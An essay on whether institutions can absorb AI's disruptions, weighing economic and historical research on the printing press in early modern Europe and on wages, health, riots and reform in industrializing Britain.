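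A modern society has too many people for anyone to know them all, so markets and bureaucracies simplify them into prices, grades and categories. Farrell and Shalizi call these simplifications coarse-grainings. A language model is a coarse-graining of a huge body of text. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argued earlier, in Science, that such models are best understood as a way for people to use information that others have gathered, rather than as intelligent agents.

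A coarse-graining always leaves something out, and some people may profit from the omission. Farrell and Shalizi take an example from the historian William Cronon. In 19th-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the top grade allowed up to 5% dirt. The owner of a grain elevator could buy 100 bushels with 2% dirt at the top price and 60 bushels with 10% dirt at a low price. He could then mix them into 160 bushels with 5% dirt and sell them all as top grade. Farmers felt the owners were robbing them but had trouble explaining how. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have the same trouble with AI, because what a model leaves out may be even harder to put into words.

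They also argue that replacing bureaucracies with AI is unrealistic. Agencies are frustrating partly because they have to serve aims that have no common measure, so replacing officials who ignore the minister with obedient software might solve only part of the problem. A benefits office, for example, has to pay people quickly, catch fraud and be fair to unusual cases. AI that makes it quicker may make it less fair, and no model can calculate how much unfairness to accept to avoid a day's delay. Officials and politicians have to make that judgement, and other people will disagree with them.

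AI could also hide bad news from a government. Under Mao, provincial officials exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved. A government that relied on AI trained to repeat the official line might miss problems in a similar way. China's DeepSeek models, for example, avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. Officials with their own agendas might also reword a question until the AI gave them the answer they wanted.

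In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (2026), Farrell says speculation about AGI helped inspire the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's project to cut the US federal bureaucracy, though he accepts that it had many other causes. According to Farrell, DOGE's supporters want officials to respond mainly to the people at the top. Other reformers, on the left and the center-right, want officials to have more freedom to respond to the public. Anyone who wants governments to adopt AI quickly, as Hammond does, has to decide which of these aims the AI should serve.

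This view fits a chatbot that helps write benefit decisions better than it fits agents that break into another company. It is also less reassuring than Narayanan and Kapoor's, since Farrell and Shalizi expect more conflict as AI and bureaucracy become intertwined and don't promise that anyone will repair the results. *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2026), a law paper, is gloomier still and calls AI "a death sentence for civic institutions". It argues that people will give machines the tasks that need wisdom and skill, which will erode the expertise their institutions depend on. If so, a court could adopt AI smoothly while its judges lose the skill to decide cases well.

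### Shocks that society may no longer absorb

In *The Destabilising Effect of Technology* (November 2026), the bloggers Gabe and Adam Shimi argue that institutions used to absorb new technologies but are losing the ability. In their model, people find a new technology's destructive uses first, because destroying things is easier than building them, and this causes a shock. Laws, treaties and cultural norms then gradually bring the harmful uses under control, and society settles at a new baseline. Nuclear bombs, for example, came about a decade before civilian nuclear electricity. But no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and nuclear power now kills fewer people per unit of electricity than most other sources.

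Gabe and Shimi blame the loss of this ability on faster technology and weaker, more rigid institutions. Suppose, with invented figures, that each new technology brings ten units of trouble and institutions can clear two units a year. If a technology arrives every six years, they clear the trouble from each one before the next arrives. If one arrives every four years, two units are left over each time, and 20 have built up after ten technologies. If technologies still arrive every six years but institutions clear only 1.5 units a year, one unit is left over each time, and 10 have built up after ten technologies.

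Slow diffusion would make the shocks less sudden but would not reduce their total. Even if each technology's ten units arrived over several decades, institutions that were too slow on average would still fall behind.

The claim that harmful uses come first is doubtful as a general rule. Doctors used X-rays to look at broken bones within months of their discovery in 1895, before anyone knew that the rays could cause cancer. The model also doesn't show that AI will kill everyone, since unabsorbed harms could instead leave society poorer and angrier for a very long time. Gabe and Shimi consider human extinction the default if development continues as it has, and they promise to connect it to the model in a later article.

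Gabe and Shimi agree with Narayanan and Kapoor more than they seem to, because both pairs think institutions have become worse at responding, at least in the United States. They disagree about whether ordinary reform can still fix this. Makrehchi (2025) suggests in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that AI is continuing the pattern of earlier technologies if labor markets, schools and the law adapt within years, and is more likely to be a break with the past if it overwhelms them within months. This test leaves out Gabe and Shimi's main worry, which is that institutions will survive the first few months and then never adapt.

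Following one kind of harm after people have agreed on a remedy would be more informative. Small hospitals, for example, already know that they need better computer security. If they get the money and staff, and attacks do less damage each year even as AI improves, that would be good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It would support Gabe and Shimi's view if the hospitals kept falling further behind for years even though everyone knew what to do. Comparing cars, social media and AI companions in a similar way could show whether the time between widespread harm and an effective response is getting longer.

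### Breakdown without a breakthrough

Institutions could also fail because people use AI for work it does badly. A fictional scenario set around 2035 describes this happening with AI that never becomes very capable. A company buys an architecture firm and replaces 99% of its architects with a chatbot. A property developer describes the apartments he wants and sees an impressive 3D model. But the chatbot only fills in a form for ordinary software that fits together standard rooms, and when it gets stuck, badly paid workers in India secretly take over. The finished building has no boiler room, overheats in summer and fills with black mold. The developer still earns more than he would have with human architects, because investors cover the company's losses and the tenants bear the consequences of the building's faults.

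Other industries do the same, and AI companies say the experts who object are just trying to save their own jobs. Most air traffic controllers are laid off, planes crash, and blackouts become common. With fewer experts left to correct its mistakes or provide new training data, the AI gets worse. In the end, a missile warning system mistakes balloons for an attack and starts a nuclear war. The scenario's author considers it very unlikely.

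The premise that AI is mediocre already looks wrong for mathematics, since such AI would not have helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. But AI can be brilliant at proofs and poor at other things, and the buyer often can't tell the difference. The story requires only that the buyer can't judge the work, that someone else is harmed by its flaws, and that the safeguards Narayanan and Kapoor rely on are gone. In the story, the government has waived almost every rule and liability for new buildings, except that they must not fall down. If the tenants could have sued over the mold, the cheap design might have been too expensive to build.

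## What printing did to Europe

The claim that institutions eventually absorb new technologies is easier to check for printing than for AI, because we know what happened after printing spread. Johannes Gutenberg set up his press in Mainz around 1450. By 1700 Europeans had cheap books, larger cities and scientific journals. They had also lived through the Reformation, tens of thousands of witch trials and more than a century of religious wars. Printing contributed to all of these, but scholars disagree about how much.

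### Cheap books and growing cities

Copying a Bible by hand took one man a year, according to Boston University's *The impact of the printing press in Europe* (2024). *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar, 2011) reports that by 1500 more than 200 European cities had a press and book prices had fallen by two thirds. *What is an Incunabulum?* (Fourie) estimates that presses produced about 20 million volumes in the first fifty years and almost 200 million in the next century. Another estimate for the first fifty years is only eight million.

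The Swiss scholar Thomas Platter recalled a school where nobody had a printed book, so teachers had to dictate each text before explaining it. Later he worked as a rope maker in Zurich to pay for books, taught himself Greek and Hebrew, and became a wealthy schoolmaster, professor and printer.

Economists had found no sign that printing affected the productivity or income of whole countries. Dittmar looked at cities instead, because most presses and readers were there. He had no income figures for most cities, so he used population. More people died in cities than were born there, so a city usually grew only if it offered migrants a better living.

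He compared 135 cities that had a press by 1500 with 319 that did not. Over the next century, the printing cities grew about 20 percentage points more, although they had grown no faster before they got their presses. The gap remained after he allowed for things like size, universities, ports and the security of property.

Printers might still have chosen cities that were about to boom, so Dittmar used each city's distance from Mainz to estimate the effect of a press. Casting metal type required a secret mixture of lead, tin and antimony. Almost all early printers were Germans, and most had been trained by Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. Cities near Mainz were therefore more likely to get a press early, for reasons that had little to do with their prospects. Doubling a city's distance from Mainz cut its chance of an early press by about 4 percentage points and its growth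 in the next century by about 2%. If the lower chance of a press accounts for all of that lost growth, a press must have added at least 50%. Dittmar's full calculation gives 78 percentage points.

That figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to more than 200 percentage points. The economist Jared Rubin, using a different sample of cities, found no relationship between distance from Mainz and growth in the sixteenth century. Most of the effect also came from port cities. Among cities without a port, those with presses grew only slightly faster, and the difference could be due to chance.

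The importance of ports suggests that printing helped by spreading commercial skills. From the 1480s, presses turned out hundreds of textbooks and manuals that taught merchants to calculate interest, convert currencies and keep double-entry accounts. Ports could make more use of these skills than inland towns because transport by water was cheap. Printing probably helped trading cities grow, but it is much harder to believe Dittmar's upper estimate that it accounted for 68% of all European city growth in the sixteenth century.

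### Presses and Protestants

Martin Luther published his Ninety-five Theses against abuses in the Catholic Church in 1517. By 1520 his works had sold more than 300,000 copies. A typical Protestant pamphlet had about eight pages, so it was cheap to print and easy to hide. Preachers could read it aloud to people who couldn't read. Books were heavy and expensive to transport, so printers usually reprinted popular works from other cities instead of importing copies. A city with its own press therefore had much better access to the new ideas.

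Rubin (2014), in *Printing and Protestants*, estimated that cities with a press by 1500 were at least 29 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1600. Like Dittmar, he used distance from Mainz to separate the effect of the press from the effects of other traits of the cities that attracted one. He also allowed for distance from Wittenberg and Zurich, where Luther and his fellow reformer Huldrych Zwingli were based. In a draft with the same title, Rubin (2012) put the effect at 52 points in 1530, 44 in 1560 and 29 in 1600. He thinks the effect faded as politics became more important, more cities got presses and the Catholic Church fought back.

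In a simple count, however, cities with presses were slightly less likely to become Protestant. Rubin explains that the Church was one of the printers' best customers, ordering liturgical books, propaganda and even indulgences, the pardons that Luther attacked. Cities with bishops therefore attracted presses but resisted the Reformation. When Rubin adjusted for bishops and other known differences, but did not use distance from Mainz in this way, the effect of having a press was 11 points in 1600 and not clearly different from zero in 1530. His evidence that printing helped Protestantism is fairly good, but the estimated size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

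The estimate also covers only regions where some cities converted and others did not, mostly in the Holy Roman Empire, a loose federation centered on Germany, so it can't explain why all of Spain stayed Catholic or all of Scandinavia became Lutheran.

Whether conversion counts as breakdown depends on the institution. When a city converted, its priests lost their legal privileges and the Church lost its property, so the Church could no longer function as a governing body there. But Protestant printing cities gained more German-language schools than Catholic ones, and many of their citizens would have called the change a reform.

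### A handbook for witch-hunters

The witch trials were a clearer failure. Between 1450 and 1750, European courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Belief in witches was much older, but medieval authorities had mostly left suspected witches alone. In the fifteenth century, some theologians began to argue that witches conspired with the devil.

In 1487 the friar and inquisitor Heinrich Kramer published this theory in a handbook, the *Malleus maleficarum*. He urged ordinary magistrates, as well as Church inquisitors, to try witches, and told them they could use torture, hearsay and indefinite detention, which the law normally forbade. Church authorities had obstructed some of his earlier prosecutions, but the book went through 28 editions by 1650 and spread his methods far beyond the places he could visit.

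In 2024 three sociologists tested the book's influence on 553 cities in and around the Holy Roman Empire, about a quarter of which held at least one trial. When the number of editions published in the previous ten years rose from about one to about three, the odds that a city would hold its first trial rose by 30%. Cities were also more likely to start holding trials if their neighbors had held them recently or if they had many trading connections. The book's effect did not appear within five years, perhaps because officials needed time to read it and see what other towns did.

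This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Distance from where the book was printed made no difference, and the count of recent editions was the same for every city in a given year, so the sociologists can't easily separate the book's effect from other things that changed in those years, such as religious tension. Printers may also have reissued the book because trials had increased demand for it. The sociologists reply that only five of the nine cities that printed it held trials, but printers could have been selling to readers elsewhere.

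Local government seems to have mattered as well, since magistrates did not have to use the *Malleus* just because it had been printed. Self-governing imperial cities had nearly six times the odds of starting trials, while members of the Hanseatic League, a network of merchant cities, had 82% lower odds. Geography may explain some of the Hanseatic difference, since most of those cities were far from where printers produced the handbook.

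The courts that used it broke down in an unusual way. They lost the ability to tell guilty people from innocent ones, but they did not run out of money or fall behind with their cases. A court that accepts hearsay and confessions under torture can get through its cases very quickly.

### The Thirty Years' War

The Thirty Years' War, which began in 1618, was the worst of the religious wars. The article *Thirty Years' War* gives a death toll of 4.5 to 8 million. Wilson (2010), in *The Thirty Years War*, counts about 1.8 million soldiers and at least 3.2 million civilians dead, and says the Empire lost at least a fifth of its people.

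Historians have argued over these losses for decades. Outram (2001), in *The Socio-Economic Relations of Warfare*, traces the low estimates for Germany, 15 to 20%, to writers who gave no clear method. The best-known high estimate, 33% in cities and 40% in the countryside, includes people who left and children who were never born. Most of the deaths were from plague and hunger. Outram blames the way armies lived among civilians, which worsened food shortages and spread disease.

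Printing helped to create the religious division behind the Thirty Years' War, but the war broke out a century after Luther's theses. In an interview for History Revealed's *Europe's apocalypse*, Wilson calls the war a struggle over the Empire's constitution as well as its religion. The ruling Habsburgs had quarreled among themselves and were close to bankruptcy, and a rival family saw an opportunity. Saxony, the strongest Protestant principality, fought at first on the Catholic emperor's side. After an early victory the emperor seized about half the landed estates in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic, which gave his enemies a reason to keep fighting. Denmark, Sweden and France intervened in turn. None of the main powers could pay its soldiers properly, so the soldiers plundered.

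Printing widened the religious divide, made it harder to suppress, and gave each side a means of propaganda. It did not create the doctrines, the empty treasuries or the emperor's refusal to compromise. Bohemia had a religious war decades before Gutenberg's press. After a Church council had the reformer Jan Hus burned in 1415, his followers fought off several crusades.

Dittmar found that the gains and losses occurred in the same places. In Germany, cities that adopted printing early grew more slowly than other cities between 1500 and 1800, and he thinks the religious conflict that printing promoted may have cancelled its economic benefits there. During the war, the output of German presses fell by about 80%. For Europe as a whole, the printing cities' lead in growth shrank from 20 percentage points after one century to 7 after three, although it was larger once Dittmar allowed for other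 differences between cities.

### How long repair took

Censorship of printing began before the Reformation. In the mid-1480s, about 35 years after Gutenberg's press, the archbishop of Mainz ordered scholars to approve German translations before anyone printed them. Most printers still worked freely, and censors soon had many to watch. Dittmar's *New media, competition and growth* records more than 7,000 firms in over 300 cities between 1454 and 1600, and finds that the death of a firm's owner tended to bring new competitors into the city. In 1557, England gave the Stationers' Company, the London printers' and booksellers' guild, control of most printing. In 1559, 42 years after Luther's theses, the pope issued an index of forbidden books for all Catholics.

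Censorship was effective enough to change how people sold books. Pettegree's *Print and the Reformation* describes how Luther and the artist Lucas Cranach developed a distinctive look for Protestant pamphlets. This helped buyers recognize the pamphlets, but in hostile countries it could also expose anyone who sold or owned them. But censorship mainly protected the authority of rulers and churches. It did little to help readers tell truth from error and could make it harder, as when the Church banned Galileo's *Dialogue*, a defense of the idea that the Earth moves around the Sun, soon after he published it in 1632.

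Scientific journals gave readers more help. The first two appeared in Paris and London in 1665, about 215 years after the printing press. The Royal Society's council had to license each issue of the London journal, and some of its members reviewed the issue first. This put people who understood the subject in charge of checking it, though the process was a long way from modern peer review. The delay is a poor measure of how slowly institutions adapted, because for much of that time there were few experimental scientists to fill a journal.

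Copyright took even longer. When English licensing lapsed in 1695, the London booksellers lost the legal basis of their monopoly. A law of 1710 then gave authors the right to control the printing of new books for 14 years, with another 14 if they were still alive. The law came 260 years after Gutenberg but only 15 years after the old system ended. Governments had long known they could protect publishers, since Venice had granted a printer exclusive rights as early as 1469, but protecting authors was new.

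The courts also recovered slowly, partly with the help of printed books, which had earlier misled them. The physician Johann Weyer published a book against witch trials in 1563. In 1631 the Jesuit Friedrich Spee argued in another book that torture would make anybody confess. Witch trials became rare in most of western Europe late in the 17th century, nearly 200 years after Kramer's handbook.

The Empire needed two attempts to make religious peace. In 1555 the Peace of Augsburg gave Lutherans and Catholics legal protection, but it left out Calvinists, the other main Protestant group, and reserved about a seventh of the Empire's land for Catholic rulers. It lasted 63 years. The Peace of Westphalia, which ended the Thirty Years' War in 1648, gave Calvinists equal rights. Wilson thinks its most important change was to turn large religious questions into local legal disputes. Few people believed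 Frederick the Great of Prussia when he tried to present his war of 1756 to 1763 as a Protestant cause.

That settlement came 131 years after Luther's theses. The Empire's population took about another 60 years to recover, and by then many of the people who had lived through the damage were dead.

### Whether printing built the modern state

Hammond expects AI to force a change of institutions, as he thinks printing did. In the second part of his series for the Foundation for American Innovation, he describes how Europe's scattered kingdoms and principalities merged into nation-states around the time of the printing press. These states raised armies, professionalized tax collection and threatened their neighbors, who had to do the same. After decades of war, they recognized each other's borders in the Peace of Westphalia. He argues that printing also made impersonal legal institutions possible,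 and with them individual liberty.

The sequence is partly true, but other causes can explain much of it. France created a permanent tax and a standing army in the 1430s and 1440s, just before Gutenberg's press. The historian Fernand Braudel counted artillery, printing and navigation as the great technological revolutions of the period. Artillery gave rulers a more direct reason than printing did to raise taxes and build larger armies.

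Germany is the hardest case for Hammond's argument. It had printing first, and it suffered some of the worst of the wars, so on his account it should have become a strong, unified state early. Instead, the settlement of 1648 adjusted the Empire's constitution and left hundreds of small territories in place, and Germany did not unite until 1871.

In the first part of the series for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond accepts that the immediate causes of the English Civil War were "complex and manifold" but blames disruptive technology for the larger pattern. The Slow Panic's *Lev AI athan*, another essay on AI, similarly says that printed pamphlets, Bibles and news fed dissent once censorship weakened. But censorship collapsed in 1641 because the government was already in trouble. Charles I had raised taxes without Parliament for years, and a Scottish army had occupied part of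 northern England in 1640. The flood of pamphlets that followed the collapse probably made compromise harder.

A more modest version of Hammond's claim is easier to defend. Printing helped dissenters organize across long distances and helped governments distribute laws and standard forms. States that survived the conflicts had a reason to become stronger and better tools for doing so. Printing did not determine which states survived or whether they became free. By 1700 France and England both had strong governments and plenty of presses, but only England's king had to share power with a parliament.

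### Places with less printing or less upheaval

Italy had 56 printing cities by 1500, more than any other country, and Venice was the center of the European book trade. Yet Italy stayed Catholic and had no religious civil war. Repression may be part of the reason, since the Roman Inquisition pursued Protestants from 1542. But the Habsburgs burned nearly 2,000 Protestants between 1523 and 1555, and part of the Low Countries still revolted against them, for both political and religious reasons.

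Places with few early presses also suffered terrible violence. Outram points to catastrophic losses in Ireland after the rebellion of 1641 and in Poland after the rebellion of 1648. In 1500, Dublin had no press, and only three cities in Poland had printing. Both countries had more presses by the time of these wars, but neither was a center of the trade.

Rough comparisons with the Ottoman Empire and China, which differed from Europe and each other in many other ways, suggest that printing was neither necessary nor sufficient for a seventeenth-century state to collapse. The Ottoman Empire had Hebrew presses from the 1490s, but Muslims there did not begin printing books in Arabic script until the 1720s. Yet large rebellions devastated Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, around 1600. China had used woodblocks for centuries and had movable type by about 1000, but it had nothing like the Reformation.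 The usual explanations for the fall of its Ming dynasty in 1644 are famine, unpaid soldiers and an empty treasury.

### Printing as a guide to AI

The history of printing can support both sides of the argument about AI. Hammond assumes that AI will be at least as destabilizing as the press. In an essay for Religion News Service, a teacher of philosophy and digital ethics compares the witch-hunting manuals to false information online. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues also compare language models to print, but they treat print as one of several technologies that societies have learned to use.

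The history of printing supports the idea that a mixed transition can last a long time. For about two centuries, the same presses produced arithmetic textbooks, Bibles and instructions for torturing witches, and Europe neither became a utopia nor collapsed. But this history is poor evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares, because they expect a machine that pursues its own goals, and a printing press could not act on its own.

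Europe's recovery from the disruption of printing is also less reassuring than it sounds. Even if AI spread no faster than the press did, a similar recovery would take until the 2200s, and some of the early remedies would suppress good science. Modern governments may do better, since they have statistics, experts and earlier mistakes to learn from. The Hanseatic cities may be the more useful precedent, if the way merchants governed them explains their low rate of trials.

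After the Thirty Years' War, land prices crashed and wages rose because landowners needed workers and there were fewer of them. This helped the survivors recover, since they could bargain for a better life even where their rulers cared little about them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right about AI, people recovering from its upheavals may not have that bargaining power, because nobody will need their work.

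## What industrialization did to Britain

Industrializing Britain had plenty of workers, whereas the Thirty Years' War had left them scarce. Population growth tripled, from about 0.36% a year before 1770 to 1.13% a year in the next half century, while machines took over spinning, weaving and threshing. By 1900 the country was far richer and its people lived longer. But for several decades in between, many workers gained little, life expectancy stopped rising, and the bodies that relieved poverty, kept order and registered births could not cope with the new towns. No earlier transition left such good records, though economists still argue about them.

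### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels, whose father part-owned a cotton mill near Manchester, published *The Condition of the Working Class in England* in 1845. He accused industrialists of growing rich on their workers' misery. The economic historian Robert Allen thinks Engels was largely right about the period he lived through. In *Engels' pause* (2009), Allen calculated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

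Allen attributes the delay to a shortage of capital, which includes houses and roads as well as mills. New technology made workers more productive only if they had enough capital to work with, and employers could not easily make up for missing capital with extra workers. He estimates that in 1810 a 10% change in the cost of labor relative to capital changed the ratio in which employers used them by only about 2%. When technology began to improve faster after 1800, capital therefore became scarce, and the return on it rose from about 10% a year in the late 18th century to more than 20% in the middle of the 19th.

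Workers on average saved nothing, so the money for new capital came from capitalists, who saved about 20% of their income, and landlords, who saved about 14%. As profits grew, investment rose from about 6% of national income in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By mid-century Britain had enough capital to match its technology, and wages began to rise with output.

When Allen ran his model without population growth, the pause disappeared, because Britain no longer had to house and equip so many extra workers. But population growth alone was not enough to cause a pause, since it was just as fast after 1860, when wages rose strongly.

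In Allen's account, wages could not have kept up with output, because profits had to rise first to pay for the capital. This argument depends on private savings being the only source of investment. A government that taxed landlords and spent the money on housing and drains could have supplied some of the capital sooner, though a parliament dominated by landlords was unlikely to do so.

### The dispute over wages

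Allen's wage figures come mostly from Charles Feinstein. In *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998), Feinstein also allowed for unemployment, the number of dependants and the costs of living in towns, and found that the average working-class family's standard of living improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s.

The economic historian Gregory Clark is much more optimistic. In his figures, real wages rose by 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, at least as fast as output per worker. Much of the disagreement is about prices. In *Pessimism preserved*, Allen combined what he considered the best parts of Clark's and Feinstein's price indexes, and the result was much closer to Feinstein's. Allen also says wages pause even in Clark's figures, though the shift away from labor is smaller.

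Most of these estimates are based on daily pay, but nobody knows exactly how many days people worked. Humphries and Weisdorf (2018), in *Unreal wages?*, avoided the problem by collecting 6,800 payments to men hired by the year and adding the value of their board and lodging. In their series, real earnings rise by 35% between 1780 and 1840. But the series also implies that the working year had lengthened from fewer than 150 days in the Middle Ages to well over 300 by the industrial revolution, so some of the extra income was payment for extra work. If a man earned 35% more but worked 300 days instead of 250, his daily pay would have risen by only 12.5%.

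Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, corrected Allen's figure for the rise in output per worker from 46% to 39%. He also pointed out that workers did not buy the same things they made. The price of cotton cloth, much of it exported, fell faster than food prices and rents. As a hypothetical example, if wages rise by 10%, the prices of what workers buy stay the same, and the prices of what they make fall by 10%, workers are only 10% better off, but their wages have risen by 22% relative to the price of what they make. Employers may still be paying as large a share of their revenue in wages, and some of the gain has gone to customers, many of them abroad. A given quantity of British exports bought about 44% fewer imports in 1840 than in 1801.

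Using prices for everything Britain produced, Crafts found that labor's share of national income rose slightly, from about 56% in 1800 to 60% in 1860. The share going to profits nearly doubled between 1770 and 1860, but mostly at the expense of landlords. He therefore disagrees with economists such as Carl Benedikt Frey, who use the period as a warning that AI could shift income from workers to owners. Crafts thinks the main problem was slow growth. Output per worker rose by less than 0.4% a year before 1830, while the population grew so fast that in earlier centuries wages would have fallen by about a quarter.

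So workers as a group probably did not lose much of their share of national income. But they gained slowly, since even Clark's figure is less than 0.7% a year. Inequality probably rose as well. According to Econlib's *Industrial Revolution and the Standard of Living*, most economic historians agree that incomes became more unequal between 1790 and 1840.

### Health in the towns

Szreter and Mooney (1998) argued in *Urbanization, Mortality, and the Standard of Living Debate* that death rates, which wages do not measure, rose in fast-growing industrial towns in the second quarter of the 19th century. They put life expectancy at birth in the largest towns at 29 or 30 years in the 1830s and 1840s, and below 26 in Liverpool and Manchester. The averages were low mainly because many children died, rather than because most adults died at 30.

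Davenport (2020), in *Urbanization and mortality in Britain, c. 1800–50*, doubts that those two decades saw a special crisis. She points out that the estimate for the 1830s came from Glasgow alone, that the Liverpool figure covered a single year, and that the Manchester figure left out the healthier outskirts that later figures included. Using seven years of deaths and consistent boundaries, she estimates life expectancy at 27 years in Liverpool and 28 in Manchester. The average across seven large towns was 33 years in both 1838–44 and the 1860s, then rose to 39 by the 1890s.

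Davenport accepts that deaths among young children rose in the 1830s, but she found the rise in villages as well as cities and thinks a deadlier form of scarlet fever was a major cause. In *Scarlet Fever and nineteenth-century mortality trends* (2020), Szreter and Mooney replied that scarlet fever became a major killer at least a decade too late to explain the rise. Davenport answered in *Nineteenth‐century mortality trends* that the disease was already killing many children by the late 1830s, and that she found no dramatic fall in urban life expectancy even with their method.

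Neither side finds a lasting improvement in the big towns before the 1870s, although wages had been rising since about 1840. Towns were much deadlier than the countryside. Around 1840, about 35 of every 1,000 people died each year in urban Manchester, compared with 21 in the rural districts nearby. But cities had been deadly before industrialization too, and life expectancy in London was only about 20 years in the early and middle 18th century. Towns then became healthier, but that progress stopped in about 1820 while more and more people moved into them.

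Adult height reflects how well people ate and how often they were ill as children. Military records studied by the economic historian Roderick Floud and his colleagues suggest that men born around 1850 were shorter than men born in the 1820s. John Komlos, another economic historian, thinks the decline began decades earlier. Both rely heavily on records of men who volunteered for the army. If better civilian jobs kept taller, healthier men from enlisting, recruits could have become shorter even if the population did not.

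### The Captain Swing riots

National averages also don't show what happened to people whose work disappeared. Hand threshing, the work of separating grain from its husks, provided up to half of a farm laborer's winter income. A horse-driven machine let each worker thresh about five times as much. In August 1830 laborers in Kent began to riot, and more than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, including arson and attacks on officials. Threatening letters bore the name of an invented leader, Captain Swing. By the end of the year, rioters had attacked 514 threshing machines. The army put down the revolt, and a special commission sentenced 252 people to death, though the authorities hanged only a few.

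Historians had blamed the riots on threshing machines, but also on the bad harvest, the loss of common land, strains on poor relief and news of revolution in France. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested the effect of the machines in 9,674 parishes, using newspaper advertisements and farm surveys to find out which had them. Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a threshing machine and 13.6% of those without.

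That comparison could be misleading, because farmers who expected riots may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes with different soils. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and British farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes entirely on heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and fewer riots in 1830–32. Before 1830, when unrest was much rarer, soil had made no clear difference to it. Using these soil differences, Caprettini and Voth estimate that each extra machine led to about 6.5 more riots, compared with about 0.4 when they did not use soil.

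The higher number probably overstates the effect of one machine. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had an advertisement that mentioned one. If the records contain only about one machine in nine, each recorded machine stands for nine real ones, and the effect of one machine falls to roughly 0.7 riots. That would still be large, since the average parish had 0.3 riots.

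The link between machines and riots was about a third as strong in the half of parishes nearest to manufacturing towns, probably because laborers there could find other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land, which left laborers with little except their wages. These two comparisons are weaker evidence because they do not use soil, but they suggest that people react more peacefully to losing their work if they have another way to make a living.

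### What failed and what replaced it

The historian Simon Szreter argues that England entered the industrial revolution with unusually strong institutions. In *Health, Economy, State and Society in Modern Britain*, he describes how every parish taxed property to support its poor and kept a register of its people. He credits this system with helping to end deaths from famine in England by the 17th century.

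The registers stopped working in most towns, partly because too many people were arriving and partly because the Church of England's records left out Catholics and many other Christians. By the early 19th century, local officials could not identify a large share of their residents. Parliament created a civil register of births, marriages and deaths in 1836, and public health campaigners could then use its figures to show how unhealthy industrial cities were.

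Other repairs took longer, as these dates show.

| Institution | Early sign of failure | First major reform | Reform that reached most people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor relief | 1795: magistrates top up wages that no longer buy enough bread | 1834: New Poor Law | 1911: national insurance |
| Policing | 1780: London needs the army to stop the Gordon Riots | 1829: Metropolitan Police | 1856: every county and borough must have a police force |
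| Factory law | 1784: Manchester doctors report on fever and overwork at a cotton mill | 1802: limits on apprentices' hours | 1867: factory laws cover most industries |
| Sanitation | 1832: cholera epidemic | 1848: Public Health Act | About 1870: cities start to spend heavily |
| The vote | 1785: Parliament rejects a plan to abolish 36 tiny constituencies | 1832: Reform Act | 1884: most men can vote |

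The first major reforms came 16 to 49 years after these early signs, and the broader ones came after about 40 to 115 years. Different signs would give different delays, and some of the failures did not begin with industry, such as the Gordon Riots, which were anti-Catholic.

Some of the first reforms did little good. The factory law of 1802 had no paid inspectors, and Parliament did not appoint any until 1833. The New Poor Law made matters worse for many people. It cut spending on relief from about 2% of national income to 1% and required people without work to enter workhouses, which separated husbands from wives. Parliament passed it when the towns were at or near their unhealthiest.

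### Growth, fear or organized pressure

Economic growth paid for the repairs but did not cause them by itself. In 1842 Edwin Chadwick, an official who had helped write the New Poor Law, recommended clean water and sewers for the cities. The Public Health Act of 1848 was supposed to make the cities provide both. Local property owners, who would have had to pay, refused, and by 1854 a campaign had driven Chadwick out of government.

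According to Szreter, the balance changed when electoral reforms between 1867 and 1884 quadrupled the number of male voters. Many of the new voters were workers who did not pay the local property tax, and they could outvote those who did. In Birmingham, Joseph Chamberlain won their support with a program of public improvements. He borrowed money to take over local monopolies and used their profits to pay for services. Other cities followed, and life expectancy rose. Davenport's work suggests that politics explains only part of this rise, because scarlet fever also became much less deadly after the 1870s.

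Fear of revolt probably mattered most in 1832. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that places near more of the Swing riots were more likely to elect reformers in 1831. But the rioters gained little. Only about 20% of men could vote after the Reform Act, and few farm laborers were among them. Two years later Parliament cut their poor relief. Between 1839 and 1848, the Chartists collected millions of signatures on petitions to give all men the vote, but Parliament rejected them all.

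Organized groups did better when they already had money, votes or labor that others needed. Protestants outside the Church of England, many of them businessmen, obtained the civil register four years after the Reform Act gave them more votes. Trade unions led the campaign to give workers the vote. Unions were strong partly because employers needed their members, an advantage that Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove.

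### The argument from speed

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Guardian in 2025 that AI would be ten times bigger than the industrial revolution and perhaps ten times faster. At that speed, if British institutions took about fifty years to respond to industrialization, institutions facing AI would have about five. If they still took fifty, people would live through the equivalent of 500 years of industrialization before the remedies arrived.

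Both numbers in this calculation are uncertain. Dividing the British delays by ten gives a range from less than two years to nearly twelve, depending on which reform one counts. "Ten times faster" could refer to inventions, their use or economic growth. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that people will take decades to put AI to use, institutions will have much longer than five years, however quickly the models improve.

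Several Asian economies have grown more than ten times as fast as early industrial Britain for decades. Ten times Britain's rate is a little less than 4% a year in output per worker. South Korea's output per person grew by more than 6% a year from the early 1960s to the late 1980s, roughly 15 times Britain's early rate. Mass protests won direct presidential elections in 1987, and health insurance covered everyone by 1989, about 25 years after rapid growth began. Korean reform was faster than Britain's, but nowhere near 15 times faster. Korea could also copy institutions that already existed elsewhere, whereas nobody has yet built institutions designed for transformative AI.

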